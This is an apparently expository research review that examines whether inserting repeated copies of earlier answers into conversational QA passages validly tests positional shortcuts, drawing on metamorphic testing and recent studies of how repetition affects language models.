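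The SDNet results are a reason not to apply this correction everywhere. SDNet's position-blind control lost only 0.1 points, so blanks don't harm every model. That control still had the earlier answers in front of the question, though, and the gaps in CoQA are short. The version of SDNet with the marker also had those answers but lost 2.9 points, which suggests it had learned to read the marked words in the passage.

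Chiang and colleagues concluded that models trained on QuAC rely heavily on the positions of previous answers rather than their text. All the tests on FlowQA support this. It lost the most when the copies moved the answers apart, and it usually chose the text after the marked answer. Its score dropped sharply without the marker but barely changed when the words of previous answers were hidden. BERT depended on the marker just as clearly, but it is uncertain how much it also used the words. Blanking equally long stretches of the passage that had never been answers would show how much of the 11-point loss came from the gaps alone.

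## How can one check that the inserted text leaves the correct answer unchanged?

The most direct check is to have people answer the same questions from the altered passage, without seeing the expected answers, and see whether they do as well as people who read the original. Chiang and colleagues report no such check. Their copies probably left most correct answers unchanged, but some of the copies in QuAC are sentence fragments, and at least one changes what the passage says.

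### The relation behind the test

The logic of such a test is well known in software testing. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to find errors in programs whose correct output is hard to determine. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network, where it is hard to confirm that no shorter path exists. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal that from y to x. A tester can therefore run the program both ways, and any difference reveals an error.

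A rule like this is a metamorphic relation: it states how the outputs must be related when the inputs are related in a known way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where f is the program, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs and Rₒ is the relation between the outputs. A program fails the test when Rᵢ is true and Rₒ is false, so the tester has to be sure of Rᵢ. In a network with one-way links, the two distances can differ without any error, and a tester who overlooked those links would blame a correct program.

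For the repeated-text test, let P be the original passage, P′ the passage with copies, q the question, and M the positions covered by the previous-answer marker. Let f(P, q, M) be the words that the model selects. The relation is then:

If q has the same correct answer in P and P′, then f(P′, q, M′) = f(P, q, M).

M′ covers the same original words as M, with their positions renumbered to account for the copies. An answer that ran from word s to word e now runs from s + C(s) to e + C(e), where C(w) is again the number of copied words before word w.

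Suppose the tester puts a copy after each of the three answers in the bakery passage. The third answer, "In 1990 she moved the business to Oslo", moves from words 16–23 to words 31–38, because copies of the first two answers, eight and seven words long, now come before it. The marker has to move too. Before the third question, it should cover the original sentence about bread and buns, which has moved from words 9–15 to words 17–23. A marker left at 9–15 would cover most of the copied bakery sentence and give the model a false history.

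The relation and F1 both compare the words of answers rather than their positions, so F1 gives the original and a full copy equal credit. This is fair, because neither of two identical sentences is a better answer. But F1 also ignores word order, which makes it slightly too generous. For example, the copy of the third answer occupies words 39 to 46. The run from word 34 to word 41, "moved the business to Oslo. In 1990 she", starts partway through the original and ends partway through the copy, yet it also scores 100 because it contains exactly the right words.

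The main results for QuAC and CoQA compare average F1 scores instead of individual answers, which is a weaker test because gains and losses can cancel out. Tran (2026) shows this with *perturber*, a library of small text edits for testing language models. Replacing words with commonly confused alternatives barely changed any model's average accuracy on a set of science questions but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

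Requiring identical answers would be too strict, because many of QuAC's questions have several good answers, and a model that switched from one to another would have done nothing wrong. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Chen co-wrote, describes this as a central tension between relations so weak that they miss failures and relations so strong that they raise false alarms. A reasonable compromise would be to compare each question's F1 before and after the insertion, using all the available reference answers.

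### Does repeating text keep the meaning?

Chiang and colleagues justify the insertion in one sentence, saying that "the meaning delivered should remain the same". This is hard to dispute for whole sentences that state lasting facts. Repeating that Cotton was a white kitten, for example, adds no information to the passage.

Sentences about events are less safe to repeat. The bakery passage ends with "A fire destroyed the shop six years later." If a fourth question asked what happened to the shop, the tester would copy that sentence, and the passage would end with that sentence twice. Most people would take this for a printing error, but someone could reasonably read it as a second fire, twelve years after the move. The answer to "When did the last fire happen?" would then change from 1996 to 2002.

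Copying part of a sentence causes more trouble, as the Gardner passage in the study's appendix shows. The fourth answer begins partway through a sentence, after the words "Gardner has been quoted as saying that". The copy omits these words and starts with a lower-case "he regarded". It is still a complete clause, but the passage now states Gardner's view directly instead of reporting a quotation.

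The copies of the fifth answer damage the passage more. In the original sentence, Gardner would not rule out the possibility that unknown forces let prayers affect the world. The first copy keeps only the end of that sentence, "as yet unknown paranormal forces may allow prayers to influence the physical world", so it reads as the article's own claim. The second copy, "prayers to influence the physical world", has no main verb, and no full stop separates it from the first. The version in Chiang's thesis copies the whole answer, including the words about not ruling it out, but its copy starts with the stray word "negative".

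None of this changes the correct answer to the fifth question, which asks whether Gardner made another related statement. A person could still find the statement about prayer. Whether the edit preserves meaning therefore depends on the definition. In *Brittlebench*, a study of how small edits affect language models, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept an edit if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed for it is lost. The Gardner passage probably meets that standard for this question, but it would not for a question about whether the article itself takes the power of prayer seriously.

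Broken sentences also make a wrong answer harder to explain. BERT replied "no answer" to the fifth question, and the cause may be the greater distance, the damaged text around the correct answer, or both. The CoQA copies are whole sentences, so the problem mainly affects QuAC, where the test gave its clearest results.

Repetition might also affect a question that asks for more information. About 11 percent of QuAC's questions are of the "Anything else?" type, including the second question about Gary Oldman, which asks for other interesting aspects of the article. The word "other" excludes what the student has already heard, so a copy of the previous answer cannot be a correct reply. Every reply that was correct before the insertion is still correct.

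Repeating a sentence could change which good answer people would choose. Writers repeat things for emphasis, so someone who sees a sentence twice may think it matters more than the rest. QuAC's reference answers come from people who saw each sentence once. If readers of the altered passage tended to choose different material, a model that did the same would lose points unfairly. But this could not explain the whole result. If FlowQA had its average score on these questions and fell to zero on all of them, its overall score would drop by about 7 points, and it actually dropped by 11.

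The position-blind controls provide some indirect evidence that the copies left most correct answers unchanged. They were given the same altered passages, fragments included, and their scores on QuAC fell only slightly. If the copies had changed the correct answers to many questions, those scores should have fallen further. But the controls scored below 60 to begin with, and changing the correct answer to a question that a model already gets wrong can't lower its score.

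### How later studies check their edits

A sound test uses copies of whole sentences that contradict nothing in the passage and create no new answer. The tester also has to confirm that people, or a capable language model, can still find the expected answer. The tester should run the same check on unaltered passages to learn how often people and models make mistakes without any copies.

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, set out similar requirements when they built FLenQA, a dataset for testing whether language models reason less well when the input gets longer. Each item is a true-or-false question that depends on two facts. For example, one sentence says that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, another that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. Levy and colleagues embedded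 the facts in texts of about 250 to 3,000 tokens. They required that:

- the relevant text stay the same at every length;
- the filler neither contradict the relevant text nor interfere with reasoning about it;
- the tester be able to control where the relevant text appears;
- each paragraph make sense as a unit, so that the input looks like something a person might give a model.

Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each fact into a paragraph without adding information, and checked the paragraphs by hand. Some of the filler came from other items of the same kind, so another paragraph could have mentioned Julie Baker and given a different age. To prevent this, they excluded any paragraph that named someone or something from the relevant text. Other filler came from books, and they inserted the facts into it only between sentences. In a third version, the filler was whole copies of the two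 relevant paragraphs in alternation.

As a baseline, five language models answered the questions from the relevant paragraphs alone. GPT-4 was right at least 98 percent of the time on each of the three tasks. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, scored between 74 and 81 percent, where guessing would give 50. This shows that the questions are answerable without filler, but it doesn't directly show that they are still answerable with it, and Levy and colleagues don't describe having people read the long versions. Still, the filler is unlikely to change the answers, because the people in the questions are invented and the filler never mentions them. A Wikipedia article about one person would be riskier filler, because nearly every sentence mentions the same "he" or "she", which could be read as referring to one of the invented people.

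Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested whether a language model answers better when it gets several copies of a document, several paraphrases of it, or several different documents with the same fact. For this comparison, every document had to support the answer by itself. To check this, they gave a strong reader, GPT-4o, one document at a time and accepted the document only if GPT-4o's answer was equivalent to the expected one. They dropped 959 of their 7,500 questions, about one in eight, because the source document failed this check.

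The dataset's creators had already graded the documents in the same way, and the new grades matched theirs for 98.6 percent of the question–document pairs. Ross and colleagues had also merged questions about the same fact and kept one wording for each group, which could have made some documents unsuitable. Rewording made little difference, though, as the grades matched for 98.7 percent of pairs where the wording was unchanged and 97.9 percent where it differed. The check is therefore repeatable, but it could still be wrong, because both rounds used the same version of GPT-4o with the same prompts, and any mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently would occur in both.

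The events in these documents are fictional, so a language model used for the check can rarely answer from memory. Without a document, the four models that Ross and colleagues tested answered no more than 4 percent of the questions correctly. But a strong model checking the Oldman passage might be able to answer from its training that Oldman played James Gordon, even if the copies had made the passage unreadable. The tester would have to ask the questions without the passage too, and set aside those that the model can answer from memory.

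Ross and colleagues checked single documents before copying and paraphrasing them. That check is enough for exact copies of whole documents, but a paraphrase can lose the answer. All four models did somewhat worse with one paraphrase than with the original document. In a repeated-text test, the strong reader should therefore get the finished passage with all its copies, along with the conversation up to that question.

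### Checks by people

Romanou and colleagues had three experts check whether the original answer still held after the four kinds of edit most likely to cause harm, such as typing errors and deleted words. The experts checked 35 examples of each edit from each of six question sets. GPT-5 then checked 2,400 examples and found only five failures. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 94 percent of the cases that both had checked. The failures came from edits that affected small but important words, such as one that split the phrase "greater than".

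The experts saw the original and the edited question side by side, which makes damage easy to notice but also makes people more likely to accept the old answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a stricter procedure for new sentence pairs that they generated with language models. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label. The researchers kept only the 368 pairs for which every label matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem. The same procedure would suit altered passages, except on open-ended questions, where full agreement is too much to expect. For those, the tester could compare people's average F1 on altered and original passages.

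Including some edits that should fail helps show whether the checker can catch a bad edit. Tran had a language model judge whether edited texts kept their meaning, and included some edits designed to change it. The model accepted only 15 percent of these, against an average of 67 percent of the edits meant to preserve meaning. The 67 percent is low partly because some kinds of edit, such as adding an emotional appeal, make a text look like a different message. For the bakery passage, a tester could insert "In 1990 she moved the business to Trondheim" and confirm that the checker rejects it.

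In a repeated-text test, the change in score can't show whether the edit was harmless, because that change is the result we need to explain. If the score falls, the cause may be the model or the edit. The approach in *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) would therefore not work here. It treats added context as neutral because the context neither raised nor lowered the scores of 26 models on average.

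A drop from the baseline can also come from how the questions were selected. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) altered exam questions in six ways, including adding neutral sentences, and a certified professional checked every altered question. GPT-5 answered 93.6 percent of them correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5 percent. But Ul Haq and Cabot had chosen only questions that each model had previously answered correctly, so the starting score was necessarily 100 percent. A model whose answers vary between runs would lose some points on those questions even without any alterations.

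### How often are the alarms false?

Cho and colleagues provide the best figures on how often tests of this kind mislead. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. Under one relation, which closely resembles the repeated-text test, a fake-news detector should give the same verdict when its input appears twice. Under another, adding irrelevant sentences to a passage should not change the answer to a question about it.

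They then ran 36 of the relations on three language models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 561,000 tests. On average, 18 percent of the tests failed. The failure rate was 12 percent for question answering and ranged from almost zero to 80 percent across relations.

Some of these failures had nothing to do with the edits. In one relation, the model got the same input again and should have given an equivalent answer, but it failed 10 percent of the time. Adding an irrelevant sentence at the end of the input led to failure in 11 percent of tests. The two figures cover slightly different sets of tasks, but they suggest that the added sentence had little effect.

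Cho and colleagues examined 967 failures by hand, drawn equally from each combination of model, task and relation, to find out how many were real. The model was at fault in 62 percent of them, and the other 38 percent were false alarms. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty edit. One edit changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and it is unreasonable to expect the same answer when the key word is unrecognisable. Other false alarms came from the comparison of answers. In question answering, 31 percent of the false alarms occurred because the program counted two differently worded replies as different answers when both meant "unknown".

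The repeated-text test avoids most of the second problem, because extractive models choose words from the passage and F1 compares those words directly, but the first problem still applies. The 38 percent rate doesn't apply to this test, since copying sentences disrupts a passage less than scrambling words does. Still, Cho's team found that edits that look harmless often go wrong in practice.

Repeating the test does not filter out faulty edits. When Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests, for ten runs in total, 46 percent of the false alarms caused by faulty edits failed every time, compared with 21 percent of the real faults. The damaged input is the same in every run, so it fails more consistently. Repetition would not filter out faulty edits in the QuAC results either, because training a model three times with different random seeds leaves any fault in the altered passages in place.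 Finding such faults would require reading the altered passages for a sample of the questions on which the models' scores fell.

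## Is repeated text neutral for the model?

Repeated text is not entirely neutral, because a copy can change how a model processes the passage even when the correct answer stays the same. In recent experiments with language models, repetition has raised accuracy, made little difference, or pushed models towards whatever was repeated. The result depended on what the researchers repeated and whether anything else in the input contradicted it.

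In a repeated-text test, the copies should affect the score only by moving the answers apart. If repetition itself helps the model, the fall in score understates the effect of distance, and if it harms the model, the fall overstates it. Chiang and colleagues largely dealt with this problem on QuAC by using position-blind controls, which received the same copies and whose scores fell little. Current language models usually get the earlier questions and answers as plain text, with no previous-answer marker to remove. A tester therefore can't build the same control and needs to know how repetition alone affects the score.

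### Repeating the whole prompt often helps

The simplest experiment is to give a language model its entire prompt twice. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, did this with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in February and March 2025. They used seven sets of questions and ran the three multiple-choice sets in two orders, with the question first and with the answer options first, which made 70 comparisons in all. They told the models not to reason before answering.

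Repetition gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), so chance alone could produce about seven significant differences. But those would be a mixture of gains and losses, so chance can't explain 47 gains and no losses.

This is likely because these models process text from left to right. When a model computes the vector for a token, it can use attention to draw information from earlier tokens, but not from later ones. Suppose a prompt consists of the bakery passage and then the question "What did she sell?" The word "bread" comes before the question, so its vector can't reflect the question. If the whole prompt appears twice, the second "bread" comes after the first copy of the question, so its vector can take the question into account.

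Several of the results fit this explanation. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, so that a single pass processes the options without the question as context. The largest reported gain came from a task that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the benefit. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 21 percent of these correctly with one copy of the prompt and 97 percent with two. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of two copies did not help.

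Most of the benefit disappeared when the models could reason step by step. Repetition then won 5 of 28 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. Leviathan's team expected this because models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, which already gives them a second copy of part of it.

A repeated-text test should provide less of this benefit, because it repeats sentences from the passage but not the question. If the question comes last, the vectors for the copied text can't include information about it. They can still include information from the whole of the original sentence. In the second "Maria Lund opened a small bakery in Bergen", the vector for "Maria" can include information about the bakery, because the bakery has already been mentioned in the first copy. BERT would gain nothing from this, because it already uses tokens in both directions, and FlowQA also processes the passage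 both ways. The benefit therefore can't have affected the QuAC results, but it could hide part of a fall in a current language model's score.

Other researchers have found less consistent gains. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, tested full repetition as a baseline for a method that needs less computation. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, full repetition raised the average score on seven question sets from 66.9 to 68.5. Scores rose on five of the sets, but fell from 62.5 to 60.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 27.8 to 27.3 on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. Of two other small models tested on MMLU, Llama 3.2-3B rose from 54.1 to 54.8 and Gemma 4-E4B fell from 74.0 to 72.9. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so Qwen's 2.2-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

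The benefit also seems to disappear in long inputs. On RULER, a set of tasks about finding and combining information in long texts, repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 77.7 to 79.2 percent with inputs of 4,000 tokens and from 80.0 to 82.3 percent with 8,000. With 16,000 tokens, repetition did not change accuracy.

Widjaja and colleagues propose repeating only about 15 percent of the prompt, choosing the tokens that are hardest to predict from the text before them. This method averaged 68.3 on the same seven question sets, almost as much as full repetition, and did not lower the score on either MMLU or MMLU-Pro. In a separate comparison, repeating randomly chosen or easily predicted tokens helped much less. The effect of repetition therefore depends on which tokens are repeated. The answers that a repeated-text test copies often contain names, dates and other hard-to-predict words,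 so copying them may help a model more than copying an equal amount of other text.

The newest evidence comes from models that take images as well as text. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave such models the image and the question twice. Average scores over 12 benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 1.7 points for all 12 models tested, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In a text-only comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, repeating the question raised the average by 3.1 points when the instructions required a direct answer, but by only 0.7 when they allowed reasoning, much as Leviathan's team had found.

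Zhang and colleagues also showed that added tokens can carry information about a problem even when the tokens themselves are blank. They inserted a block of spaces after an image and a multiple-choice question, then made the model choose an option using only the spaces and the cue "Answer:", with no direct access to the image or the question. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 40.9 points higher than with the cue alone, compared with 44.4 points higher when it had access to everything. The gain from the spaces largely vanished when the researchers stopped the block from drawing on the earlier input, so the model had evidently stored information about the problem in its vectors for the spaces.

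The best kind of block varied by model. Spaces helped Qwen2.5-VL-32B but added only 0.2 points for MiniCPM-o 4.5, and Latin-like dummy text helped neither. Under normal conditions, where the model could use the whole input, inserted spaces improved answers much less than inserted images did, so the practical effect of such blocks in text may be small. Even so, a tester can't assume that inserted text has no effect just because it adds no information.

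### Extra copies of the evidence barely change accuracy

Ross and colleagues ran the most direct test of exact repetition. They asked four language models, three from the Llama 3 family and one from Gemma 3, the same 1,900 questions about fictional events, with one to five documents in the prompt. The documents were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or different documents that supported the same answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged correct.

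| Documents in the prompt | Llama (1B) | Llama (3B) | Llama (8B) | Gemma (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One original | 53.2 | 69.6 | 72.6 | 68.9 |
| Two copies | 56.6 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Three copies | 56.9 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| Four copies | 54.4 | 67.6 | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| Five copies | 52.5 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 68.2 |
| Five paraphrases | 56.7 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| Five different documents | 77.2 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 80.1 |

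Only three of the 16 results with exact copies differ significantly from the result with one original. The smallest model gained 3 to 4 points with two or three copies, and the 3B model lost 3 points with five. The two larger models' accuracy never changed by more than 0.7 points, even though five copies of a typical document total about 2,500 words. Five different documents raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points, so the models could use more text when it stated the fact differently.

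These results seem to conflict with the gains from repeating a whole prompt, but Ross and colleagues repeated only the documents, which gave the copies no more access to the question than the original had. If the question comes first, the original document can already reflect it, and if it comes last, neither the original nor the copies can.

The finding is reassuring for repeated-text tests, but the task was easy because every document supported the correct answer and nothing in the prompt suggested a different one. In a QuAC conversation, most of the copies repeat the answers to other questions, and the model has to ignore those to find the right answer.

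In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) came a little closer to that situation. They used the HotpotQA dataset, whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, a search program supplied five passages, and the model had to return an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the passages it had used. The researchers then duplicated one passage, preferably one that the model had listed and that actually supported the answer.

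Duplicating the passage left Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on 200 questions unchanged at 58.5 percent. Removing the same passage cut accuracy to 28.5 percent, so the passage mattered. GPT-5.2 went from 69 to 67 percent on 100 questions after the duplication, a difference well within chance. On 100 questions from a second dataset of the same kind, Qwen-3 8B went from 54 to 51 percent.

The models' accounts of their evidence changed more than their answers did. Jain and Vedam combined the changes into one measure of divergence:

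D = 0.5 × (change in the passages used) + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (change in confidence)

The first term is the share of listed passages that appear on only one of the two lists. It is 0 if the lists match and 1 if they have no passages in common. D averaged 0.074 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.077 for GPT-5.2 after duplication, compared with 0.63 and 0.53 after removal. In one case, the question was whether Badly Drawn Boy or Wolf Alice had the higher ratio of instruments to people. Qwen-3 8B answered correctly both times, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5 when one passage appeared twice.

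Jain and Vedam conclude that duplication is not fully neutral even when it doesn't change accuracy. That is probably right, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. D can't be negative, so any instability in the model's replies makes the average positive, and Cho and colleagues found that even an identical input can produce a different answer. The study doesn't report a fair baseline, which would be the divergence between two runs on the same unaltered prompt. D would also rise if the copy had its own label and the model cited the copy instead of the original, even though it relied on the same text. Average confidence hardly changed. The gap between stated confidence and correctness went from 0.422 to 0.424 for Qwen-3 8B and from 0.309 to 0.338 for GPT-5.2, and neither change was significant.

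A smaller experiment in the same study varied where the copy went. It used 60 HotpotQA questions and Qwen-3 8B.

| Position of the copy | Accuracy (%) | Questions whose result changed | Change in passages used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 58.3 | – | – |
| Before all the passages | 56.7 | 3 | 0.094 |
| Directly after the original | 58.3 | 4 | 0.083 |
| After all the passages | 56.7 | 1 | 0.050 |

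A repeated-text test uses the middle placement. That placement left accuracy unchanged, but only because two questions went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The model's list of passages changed least when the copy came last, which suggests that part of the effect comes from the copy's position, not from repetition itself. With 60 questions, though, the differences between placements could easily be noise.

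### More copies of a word can raise or lower its probability

Whether repetition strengthens or weakens a word can also depend on where the model has to use it. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured the probability that a language model would produce it next. In one condition, the model predicted the next word directly after the repetitions. In the other, it had to supply the last word of a new sentence that followed them, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". The prompts were otherwise the same.

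In the three models Wang checked, more copies made the word more likely directly after the block, until the effect levelled off at about 20 copies. Across 13 models, the word's probability in the new sentence usually rose and then fell as copies were added. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22 percent with 3 copies and 6.5 percent with 30. For ModernBERT-base, a recent relative of BERT that also uses text in both directions, it was 67 percent with 3 copies and 37 percent with 30.

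Wang reports that the decline occurs in all 13 models, but the main statistic can't support that claim. For each word, it takes the highest probability at any number of copies, subtracts the probability at 30 copies, and divides the difference by the highest probability. The highest probability is chosen from a set that includes the one at 30 copies, so the result is never negative. Its average is therefore positive unless every word peaks at 30. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the average probability was still rising at 30 copies, yet the statistic shows a 14 percent drop.

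The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 start to fall before 30 copies. In four models that Wang examined more closely, the average probability was reliably higher at the peak than at 30 copies, by 1.6 to 14.1 percentage points. So the decline is real in most of these models, though not shown in all of them.

Many copies of the noun made it less likely than a few copies did, but still far more likely than none. With 30 copies, the probability of the original noun was between 4 and 26 percent. When Wang removed the copies or replaced them with random words or with "table" repeated 30 times, it fell below 0.1 percent in all four models. Replacing the copies with words of related meaning gave only 1 to 3 percent, so the effect depends on the exact word.

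Wang also measured how much attention the models gave the repeated block when filling in the new sentence. In three left-to-right models, the block's total share grew with the number of copies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, it rose from 11 percent with 3 copies to 47 percent with 30. The word became less likely even though the block as a whole received more attention. The measurements cover only ten words and don't show why the word became less likely.

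These prompts are very different from a passage with a few repeated sentences. People don't write blocks of 30 identical nouns, and the models had no passage to read and no question to answer. "The word I keep thinking about is" also has no correct ending, so a falling probability is not an error. A repeated-text test normally adds one copy, for a total of two. In 11 of the 13 models, the average probability peaked at three copies or more, so one extra copy would more likely raise the probability of a word than lower it. Repeated-text tests still need careful measurement, because the same repetition can have opposite effects at two places in the text only one clause apart.

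### Repetition can settle a conflict

Repetition has a much larger effect when a model has to choose between claims. Ross and colleagues describe it as a tiebreaker in such cases, and they cite two studies that help explain why it had so little effect in their own tests, which used a single uncontested fact.

The first study, Naphade's *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), looks at paraphrases. Naphade collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and about 15,000 web documents that argue for one side or the other. A model first answered without documents. Naphade then added documents that opposed its answer, one after another, and recorded whether the answer changed. The documents were all different in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other. The results are averages over 200 questions.

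| Model | Answers changed by different documents (%) | Answers changed by paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

In all four models, paraphrases of one document changed more answers than different documents did. However, it took fewer different documents to change an answer. When Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer, it did so after an average of 1.3 different documents or 1.7 paraphrases. For this model, different documents were more effective when it saw one or two documents, and paraphrases were more effective when it saw more.

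Naphade takes this as a sign that the models mistake repetition for agreement. But part of the gap could come from the number of documents available. Each side of a question has fewer than five documents on average, whereas GPT-4o could write as many paraphrases as needed. If the paraphrase condition reached a high number of documents more often, the models had more chances to change their answers. Many of the web documents are also weak, and one of the printed examples is just a reference-list entry, so a series of good paraphrases could change more answers than a mixed set for reasons unrelated to repetition.

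Paraphrases had less influence when the models already had one document from each side. All answers then became harder to change, and for Llama 3.1 70B, different documents became more effective than paraphrases. Some of the smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

The second study used exact copies and is easier to interpret. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product, each attributed to an invented source. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. With one table per source, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

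To measure a preference, Schuster and colleagues compared the probability of an answer with and without the sources:

SP = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

They then set one government table against social media users' claim in three ways and measured how far SP moved from its value when each side had one table.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in SP (percentage points) |
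|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that named two users | 6.2 |

There is more reason to believe a claim when a second user makes it, but not when the same user repeats it. The models, however, responded mainly to repetition. Repeating the table had nearly the same effect whether or not it came with a new source, while a new source without a new table had little effect. With the table repeated, all 13 models favoured the social media claim over the government's. The researchers averaged over the different orders of the tables and options, so position can't explain the result. Since the people and products were invented, the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge either.

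This finding may not apply as strongly in other settings, because the models had to answer at once, without reasoning, and the two claims were designed to be equally plausible, which is when a small influence has the most effect. Adding "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" to the prompt weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preferences.

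Training worked better. Schuster's team fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. The training minimised

L = 0.2 × KL(T(U) ‖ S(U)) + 0.8 × KL(T(U) ‖ S(R))

Here U is the prompt without repetition, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. T is the original model's answer probabilities, S is those of the model in training, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term defines neutral repetition precisely, since it is zero only if the repeated table changes nothing. Together with a prompt about the credibility of sources, the training cut the shift caused by repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between social media and government sources. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the change carried over to new kinds of source.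 It is unknown whether it would carry over from tables to ordinary passages.

The sentences in a QuAC or CoQA passage rarely contradict one another, so a repeated-text test doesn't create this kind of conflict. But a model can still assign two sentences similar probabilities, and repetition might then determine which one it chooses. In the bakery passage with three questions, the three sentences that answer them appear twice, and the sentence about the fire appears once. A model biased towards repeated text would be less likely to choose the fire, which is never the right answer. Repetition would raise its score without improving its reading of the passage, offsetting some of the harm from greater distance. A tester can prevent this by also copying sentences that answer none of the questions.

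## Does a fall in score show that the model relied on position?

A fall in score shows that something about the inserted copies hurt the model, but it doesn't by itself show that the model relied on position, because the copies change more than the distance between answers. On QuAC, the position-blind controls rule out most other explanations, because their scores fell little on the same altered passages. The controls can't rule out, however, that the full models chose a copy because it looked like an answer that nobody had given yet.

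### Four explanations for the same fall

A model could lose points on the altered passages for at least four reasons:

- **Distance.** The model learned to look near the previous answer, and the copies moved the correct answer away from there.
- **Length.** The model does worse on longer passages, whatever the added text contains.
- **New candidate.** The model learned that marked text is already used up, so it treats an unmarked copy of that text as a fresh answer.
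- **Unfamiliar text.** The training passages had few or no repeated sentences, and repetition disrupts the model in some general way.

Only the distance explanation makes the fall evidence of a positional shortcut.

The new-candidate explanation is easy to confuse with distance because both predict the same mistake. When a question asks for other interesting aspects, as the second one about Gary Oldman does, a model could learn the sensible rule of choosing something noteworthy that is not marked as an earlier answer. This rule excludes the original sentence about Sirius Black but not its unmarked copy. A model that relied on the marks without comparing the sentences could make the bad mistake of choosing the copy, wherever it was, without using distance.

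### What the position-blind control rules out

Chiang and colleagues trained control models without the marker, and on QuAC these lost about a fifth as many points as the full models. Length and unfamiliar text can therefore explain only a small part of the fall, unless the marker makes a model much more sensitive to them.

This comparison does not rule out the new-candidate explanation, which applies only to models with the marker. A position-blind model receives almost identical input for the original sentence and its copy, so if the original was a poor answer, the copy is too. With the marker, one sentence is marked and the other is not, a combination that would hardly ever have appeared in the model's training data. Subtracting the control's fall from the full model's fall therefore removes none of this effect.

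The other findings on QuAC support the distance explanation, but less clearly than they seem to. FlowQA usually chose the text right after the marked answer, which fits both explanations because that text was the copy. FlowQA also seems to have made little use of the words of earlier answers, but a model can avoid marked text without using its words. The copies lowered the score most when the next answer was close to the previous one. However, questions with nearby answers often ask for more on the same subject, which also makes a copy of the previous answer a more plausible reply.

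Moving the mark from the original sentence to the copy, while leaving the rest of the altered passage unchanged, could separate the two explanations. The correct answer would then come right after the marked text, as it did before the insertion, but an unmarked version of the previous answer would still be available. If the score recovered, the model had relied on distance; if it stayed low, the unmarked sentence was the more likely cause. Chiang and colleagues did not report such a test.

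Distance is still the most likely reason the QuAC models depended on the marker, especially for FlowQA, but the fall in score doesn't measure the size of the distance effect.

### Can longer input explain the fall?

On QuAC, length can account for at most a point or two of the fall in score. Length matters more on CoQA, where the copies add more text, and in tests of current language models, where a position-blind control is usually missing.

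Added length can lower a language model's accuracy even when the added text is only copies of the evidence. Levy and colleagues tested this with a version of FLenQA that alternates copies of the two key paragraphs to fill inputs of up to 3,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, although they had expected no loss because the evidence was everywhere and there was no irrelevant text to distract the model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with these copies than with irrelevant filler, so both the length and the content of the filler mattered. With irrelevant filler, average accuracy over five models fell from 92 to 68 percent.

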